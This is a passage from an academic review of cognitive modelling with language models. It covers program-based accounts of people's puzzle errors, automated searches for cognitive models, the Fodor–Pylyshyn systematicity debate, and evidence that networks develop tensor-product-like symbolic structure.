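3. Delete any lines that no longer affect the output.
4. Run the program and keep it only if it gives the person's answer. On grids of ten or more cells, up to two cells may differ.

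LeGris and colleagues first excluded blank grids, copies of grids on the screen and answers that were wrong in only one or two cells, since these looked like slips. They also excluded puzzles for which they had no reference program. This left 7,402 wrong attempts, and BCSS reproduced 3,636 of them (49%).

For the puzzles with human-written reference programs, they compared BCSS with a search through every possible change to a single line:

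| Method | Programs tried | Wrong attempts reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| BCSS | About 40,000 | 52.5% |
| All one-line changes | About 16.7 million | 25.8% |

BCSS also found 89% of the matching programs that the exhaustive search had found. Its main advantage is that it can change several lines at once, which would create too many combinations for an exhaustive search. The LLM also received the person's answer in advance, while the exhaustive search tried every change without that guidance.

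The programs for wrong answers tended to be shorter than the reference programs. This alone means little, because BCSS can replace or delete lines but can't make a program longer. As a control, LeGris and colleagues ran the same procedure with the correct answer in place of the wrong one.

| Source of reference programs | Shortening for wrong answers | Shortening for correct answers |
|---|---|---|
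| People | 19.1% | 5.2% |
| LLM | 24.3% | 2.7% |

They conclude that people often settle for a rule that is simpler than the right one. The control may not be strict enough to show this. The reference program already gives the correct answer, so the LLM could leave it almost unchanged. To produce a wrong answer, the LLM had to change what the program does, which can easily make other lines irrelevant. Wrong answers that no participant gave would be a better control.

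### Matching programs and mental processes

A program that reproduces an answer may not be the process that produced it. BCSS found a median of two different programs for each wrong answer it could reproduce. LeGris and colleagues also tested it on 148 artificial errors made with known programs. With up to three changed lines, BCSS found a matching program for all but one, but it recovered the program used to make the error only about two thirds of the time. Most of the artificial errors came from changing a single line. The programs for human errors differed from the reference program by nearly three lines on average, so they may be harder to identify.

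Another reason for caution is that only 23% of the reproduced attempts had a program that solved at least one of the worked examples the participant had studied. For the rest, it is hard to see how the participant could have inferred the program's rule from the examples, though some participants may have had a better rule in mind and applied it badly.

BCSS reproduced LLMs' errors about as often as people's. It accounted for 54% to 63% of the wrong answers from GPT-OSS-120B, depending on how much reasoning that model did, and 51% of those from Qwen3.5-27B. These LLMs do not run programs in the language that BCSS uses. A short program can therefore describe an error well without showing that the system used explicit symbols to make it.

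By Wang's standard, BCSS is still at the stage of generating hypotheses, because the LLM receives the answer before it writes the program. Running the program filters out accounts that don't fit the answer, but an account that passes may fit only by accident. Researchers could test further by giving the same participant another grid for which the candidate programs predict different answers. LeGris and colleagues suggest recording response times and eye movements, or asking people to think aloud.

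BCSS needed 8,246 programs to describe 3,636 attempts, so its output also has to be compressed. Any general pattern has to come from comparing the programs. LeGris and colleagues used an LLM to classify the errors, and it was right about 85% of the time on programs with known errors. The most common kind of error, in 45% of the classified attempts, was applying the right operation to the wrong feature, such as choosing the rightmost object instead of the least common one.

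### Automated searches for cognitive models

Earlier projects used LLMs to search for a single model of many people's choices. The best known is GeCCo (Guided generation of Computational Cognitive Models). *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes how its LLM writes a model as a Python function, receives feedback on how well the model predicts people's choices, and revises it. The resulting models have adjustable parameters and can predict new choices, so they compress behaviour more than BCSS does. Oh and Gobet report that these models matched or exceeded both Centaur and the best hand-built models.

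GeCCo's success is good evidence that a model doesn't have to be opaque to predict well. However, its search inherits biases from the LLM's training data, so it may keep returning to theories psychologists have already published. A method called SPICE avoids this by training small networks on people's choices and then looking for short equations that describe what the networks learned, but it can express fewer kinds of model. Neither method solves the problem of multiple mechanisms, because a search can produce different programs that make indistinguishable predictions.

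*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) adds a check for psychological plausibility. Its system, DisCo, scores models partly by the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × log-likelihood

Here k is the number of fitted parameters and n is the number of responses, and lower values are better. With 1,000 responses, an extra parameter adds 6.9 to the value, so it has to raise the log-likelihood by about 3.5 to be worthwhile. The formula penalizes complexity but not implausible assumptions, such as memories growing stronger with disuse.

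On three tasks, DisCo's models matched or beat the BIC scores of models designed for each task. Without the plausibility check, the search sometimes found models with even better scores, but they tended to violate psychological constraints, and their links to other measures of cognition were inconsistent. This is direct evidence that a model can predict better but explain worse, even when every line of it is readable.

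*Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) aims for explanations in words instead of code. An LLM writes out its reasoning before each prediction of people's choices between gambles, and is rewarded for accurate predictions. Wang considers this reasoning stronger evidence than a plausible explanation added afterwards. But reasoning that helps an LLM predict a choice may not describe how the person made it.

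Van Rooij and Guest argue that nobody can automate cognitive science, because generating theories is provably intractable. Such a proof rules out an efficient method that always succeeds, but a search can still find useful models in particular cases, as GeCCo and DisCo did. Their concern about leaving theory to a machine has more support. DisCo's plausibility check relies partly on task-specific constraints, so someone still has to decide what a sensible model of each task would look like.

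## Whether trained networks already do the symbolic work

A hybrid model needs an explicit symbolic part only if its neural part cannot do the same work. If a trained network already builds and manipulates something like symbols, a modeller might drop the symbolic part and keep the network. Cognitive scientists have argued about this since long before LLMs.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that the mind is not a neural network at the level of thought. Their main argument concerns systematicity, the fact that mental abilities come in families:

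1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. The only good explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and that mental processes respond to the arrangement.
3. The representations in a neural network have no such parts or arrangements.
4. Therefore the mind, considered as a system that thinks, is not a neural network.

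Fodor and Pylyshyn compare learning a language from a phrase book with learning it as a native speaker. Someone with a phrase book could learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Nobody has gaps like this in their native language. Fodor and Pylyshyn call a mind with such gaps "punctate" and think a theory of the mind should explain why no such minds exist.

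A second argument, from productivity, is that people can in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences, and a finite mind can manage this only by applying rules to parts repeatedly. Defenders of networks replied that people soon get lost in sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed this to limited memory, since people easily follow a long sentence about the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat. But they rested their case on systematicity, which requires no claim about unlimited abilities.

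Defenders of a language of thought accept that a network can implement a symbol system, just as a computer's circuits do. *Systematicity redux* describes the resulting dilemma. If a network cannot explain systematicity, it is an inadequate theory of the mind, but if it explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought, it only describes the hardware and is not an alternative to a language of thought.

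Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, replied that the argument proves too much, because it would also rule out networks that implement symbol systems. He traced the mistake to neglecting distributed representation, in which a network spreads one concept over many units. The resulting pattern can have internal structure that a single unit lacks.

### What modern networks can do

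Griffiths and colleagues argue that modern networks now show the abilities that once seemed to require symbols. They consider three.

The first is compositionality, the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. LLMs can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes, a combination that was probably not in their training data. Image generators can draw a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square, but they still sometimes attach a property to the wrong object, or fail when a request combines many properties or rare ones.

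Evidence on productivity includes an analysis of GPT-2, an LLM from 2019, in which about 67% of the model's sentences had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. Mistakes could inflate this figure, since "the dog are barking" would also count as new, but the novel sentences were generally grammatical, though less reliable about facts. Many standard networks do worse on sequences longer than those in their training data, but special training and better ways of encoding position reduce the problem.

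The third ability is learning from a few examples, which depends on inductive biases, the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer one solution to another. A learner told that "1,2 → 3" is a valid string might guess that "3,4 → 5" is valid too, because it continues the number line. Another might guess "3,4 → 3", which shares more characters with the original. Untrained networks have weak biases and need a lot of data. A network can acquire stronger biases through meta-learning, or practising on many small learning problems. If one feature, such as shape or colour, determines the right answer in all of them, the network comes to favour that feature when it learns a new category. Distillation from a Bayesian model works on the same principle.

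These results weaken the older argument that human behaviour shows the mind uses symbols, because systems without built-in symbols now behave similarly. However, the networks learned from language, mathematics and computer code, all of which have symbolic structure. Griffiths and colleagues therefore use symbols to describe the problem that people and networks solve, which is Marr's computational level. Networks could then describe how people solve it, which is the algorithmic level, and might also account for the ways people fall short of the ideal. A remaining gap in this account is that an LLM needs far more text than a child hears.

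### Good behaviour without an explanation

Some of the main evidence for compositionality in trained networks comes from a small network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni described in 2023. They trained it on many made-up languages with phrases like "dax blicket zup". Each language had its own words for colours and operations, and the network had to interpret other phrases from a few examples. Lake and Baroni concluded that it could be as systematic as people.

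Two groups have since examined the same network more closely. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, found that 179 of its 200 test languages used a combination of operations that had also occurred in training, apart from the choice of words and colours. The network could therefore have done well partly by recognizing old patterns. On its worst language it answered only 41% of the questions correctly, often treating the word for "twice" as if it meant "three times". This result is weak evidence about its typical performance, but it is hard to reconcile with a general grasp of the rules.

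Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, point out that every training language had exactly four colour words and three operations. The network had trouble with rules even slightly outside the range it had practised. Lake and Baroni's human participants did the task without any such practice.

These failures concern one small network, and LLMs might do better. Goodale and Mascarenhas have a deeper objection that would apply even to perfect performance. If a language had only four sentences, "a likes a", "a likes b", "b likes a" and "b likes b", a network could store them as a list and never make a mistake. But the list would not explain why every speaker knows all four sentences instead of only some of them. A rule that any name can go in either position would explain it. A symbol system could also leave out one of the sentences, but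 only with a special restriction.

*Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) likewise stresses that Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge is about representations. To answer it, researchers have to look inside the network.

### Tensor product representations

A network represents a sentence as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Adding the word vectors together would lose the order of the words, because "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same total. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

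The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a solution, the tensor product representation (TPR). It assigns one vector to each word, called a filler, and another to each position in the sentence, called a role. It binds a filler to a role by multiplying every number in the first vector by every number in the second. The products for each word form a matrix, and the sum of these matrices represents the sentence.

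For a small example, leave out the verb and use these vectors:

- cats = (1, 2) and dogs = (3, 1)
- subject = (1, 1) and object = (1, −1)

Binding cats to the subject role gives (1×1, 1×1, 2×1, 2×1) = (1, 1, 2, 2). The other pairs work the same way:

| Sentence | Subject pair | Object pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | (1, 1, 2, 2) | (3, −3, 1, −1) | (4, −2, 3, 1) |
| Dogs chase cats | (3, 3, 1, 1) | (1, −1, 2, −2) | (4, 2, 3, −1) |

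The two sentences now have different vectors, although both use the same vectors for cats and dogs. To recover the subject of the first sentence, take the sum two numbers at a time, multiply each pair by the subject vector, add, and divide by 2, which is the subject vector's squared length:

((4×1 − 2×1) / 2, (3×1 + 1×1) / 2) = (1, 2), which is cats

The object vector gives ((4 + 2) / 2, (3 − 1) / 2) = (3, 1), the vector for dogs. This formula works because the two role vectors are at right angles. Other role vectors also allow exact recovery, as long as none is a weighted sum of the rest.

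A real network might store the same information in a stretched, rotated or shifted form:

representation = W × (sum of the bound pairs) + b

Here W is a matrix that mixes the numbers and b is a fixed vector that shifts them. The result looks arbitrary to a person, but later parts of the network can easily undo the change.

### Looking for symbols inside networks

Smolensky proposed TPRs as something that engineers could build into a network. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary networks develop them without being designed to. Their method, DISCOVER, has three steps:

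1. Choose a set of roles, such as each item's position counted from both ends of a list.
2. Adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula reproduces the network's own vectors as closely as possible.
3. Put the formula's vectors in place of the network's own, let the rest of the network run, and count how often its whole output is correct.

They began with four kinds of small network that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. When the formula counted positions from both ends, average accuracy was above 99% in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and task, and 97.3% in the other. A formula that gave every letter the same role failed for these networks. It succeeded for networks trained to put letters in alphabetical order, a task in which the original order does not matter, so the method does not find structure everywhere.

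McCoy and colleagues next tested seven LLMs with downloadable weights, including versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen. LLMs have a separate vector for each token, so they examined the vector for the full stop, where information about the whole sentence could accumulate, and trained another network to reconstruct the sentence from it. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the formula's vectors worked perfectly. For more complicated sentences, roles based on word order worked better than roles based on grammar, so the full stop's vector seems to encode mainly word order.

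The most extensive tests used GPT-OSS-20b, an LLM from OpenAI, on arithmetic, syllogisms, short computer programs and three ways of rewriting sentences. This time, vectors computed from the formula replaced the LLM's own vectors for the whole problem at every layer, and the LLM itself produced the answer. With roles designed for each task, such as "adjective describing the object", its accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal.

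### Editing one part of a representation

A formula might reproduce a network's vectors without capturing the parts that matter to its behaviour. If the parts are real, we should be able to change one without changing the others. In the example above, let birds be (0, 2). Subtracting the pair for dogs as object from (4, −2, 3, 1) and adding the pair for birds as object gives (1, 1, 4, 0), which still has cats as its subject but now has birds as its object.

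McCoy and colleagues made 31 kinds of edit like this to GPT-OSS and checked whether it then answered as if the input had been different. They succeeded 90.3% of the time on average. Some examples:

| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
| Change 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4, so that the answer goes from −14 to −34 | 97.8% |
| Change which function a program calls | 95% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject, so that polite tourists become polite economists | 98.0% |
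| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |

Editing only a word's own vectors was usually enough to change the word's identity. Moving a word to a new role worked much less well unless the researchers also edited the vectors of later words, so the LLM seems to spread information about structure across the sentence.

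A network might also pass these tests without real symbols by having one unanalysed feature for "cats as subject" and an unrelated one for "cats as object". Fodor and Pylyshyn had already rejected this idea because it doesn't explain why a mind with the first feature should have the second. McCoy and colleagues tested for it by fitting the formula without certain pairs, such as the letter C in third place, and then using it on lists that contained them. If the pairs were unrelated features, the best strategy would be to put the leftover letters in the empty places at random, which is right one time in six for three letters. The formula did much better than this for nearly all the small networks, for the LLMs' full stops, and for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic.

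This is strong evidence that the networks reuse the same parts in different roles. It does not show that they can use a word in a role in which they have never seen it, because McCoy and colleagues withheld pairs from the formula but not from the networks. Earlier research suggests that networks often can't. When "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject in a network's training data, the network often made mistakes with sentences in which the word was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may produce orderly representations only for the combinations it includes. If so, the networks still don't provide the guarantee that Goodale and Mascarenhas demand.

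The tests also depend on researchers guessing suitable roles, which is easier for arithmetic than for open-ended conversation. They describe the vectors but don't show how the network computes them.

### Eliminating, implementing or approximating symbols

There are two classic positions on how symbols relate to networks. Eliminativists hold that the success of networks lets psychologists drop symbols from their theories, or keep them only as rough summaries. Implementationalists, including Fodor and Pylyshyn, hold that a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one.

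McCoy and colleagues reject both positions in favour of limitivism, which Smolensky proposed in 1988. On this view, symbols play a real role in how a network works, but the network only approximates a symbol system. It would match one exactly only in some limit, such as endless training or no noise. They cite the 90.3% success rate as evidence because the edits usually worked but not always. This is weak support on its own, since the failures could equally come from a poor choice of roles or an imperfect fit of the formula.

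McCoy and colleagues also found that, for GPT-OSS, the network that reconstructed complex sentences was right 71% of the time with the LLM's own vectors and 96% of the time with the formula's, even though it had been trained only on the LLM's. They infer that the LLM's vectors contain a noisy version of a symbolic structure, which the formula makes exact. The formula starts from the correct words and positions, so it may also restore information that the LLM had lost. That would still fit their account, but they tested how a separate network uses the vectors, not how the LLM does.

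The departures from exact symbols may be useful because people's reasoning also mixes rules with content, and modelers have to add such effects separately to an exact symbol system. Pavlick argues that psychologists don't yet need to settle whether a network's symbols are real or "mere implementations". Experiments can decide between a network and an explicit symbolic model if the two make different predictions about people, including their response times and brain activity. Otherwise, it hardly matters which one psychologists use.

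### The case for keeping explicit symbols

Even if thinking is entirely neural, a theory of it might still need symbols. Silver and Mitchell (2023), in *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI*, argue that symbols are mainly tools for communication, which people use to describe and justify neural processes to themselves and others, and to guide what they learn. By the same reasoning, a scaffold can describe a process well even if the process doesn't contain one.

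An explicit symbolic part is also much easier to read. In the café model, it is a few equations. By contrast, McCoy and colleagues needed more than 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips to analyse one LLM on six narrow tasks, and they had to propose the roles themselves.

Coherence is another advantage of an exact program, because an approximate symbol system can fail at any step. If each step is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, a ten-step calculation is entirely right only 82% of the time. If an exact program's answers differ from people's, the modeller can attribute the mismatch to the theory's assumptions rather than to calculation errors.

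Finally, a modeller can change one assumption in a program and leave the rest alone. In the tug-of-war program, raising the chance of an injury from 5% to 20% lowers the probability that Ana is strong, given that she won, from 0.73 to 0.70, and nothing else in the program changes. The edits to GPT-OSS changed information from the input, such as which noun an adjective described, rather than a background belief, such as how common injuries are. A modeller could state the new injury rate in a prompt, but could not be sure that the LLM's other assumptions stayed the same.

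### What each view implies for hybrids

The positions lead to different expectations about how well hybrids will predict people, compared with networks alone, as networks improve:

| View | The hybrid's lead in predicting people | Remaining use of the explicit part |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminative | Disappears, and may reverse where people depart from rules | A rough summary |
| Implementational | Disappears once networks implement the right symbol system, and persists until then | The actual theory of how people think |
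| Limitivist | Shrinks, but may persist where exact structure matters, as in long calculations or unusual combinations | A close approximation to how people think |
| Symbols at the computational level only | Shrinks as networks capture more of how people think | A statement of the problem people solve |

The evidence so far is mixed. In the study of indirect remarks, the hybrid's advantage over a single prompt disappeared with GPT-4o. That result is consistent with every row of the table. Newer LLMs' direct answers still differ from those of Bayesian and RSA models. This does not show that a hybrid would predict people better, because the comparison is with formal models.

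A more informative experiment would run several generations of LLMs, alone and inside the same scaffold, on combinations absent from their training data. Human answers to the same items would show whether people answer as the exact model predicts or make the same errors as the networks. If the hybrid's lead disappeared on familiar items but remained on new combinations, that would count against the eliminative view. If networks alone also predicted people's mistakes on the new combinations better than the hybrid did, the explicit part could be justified only by what it explains.
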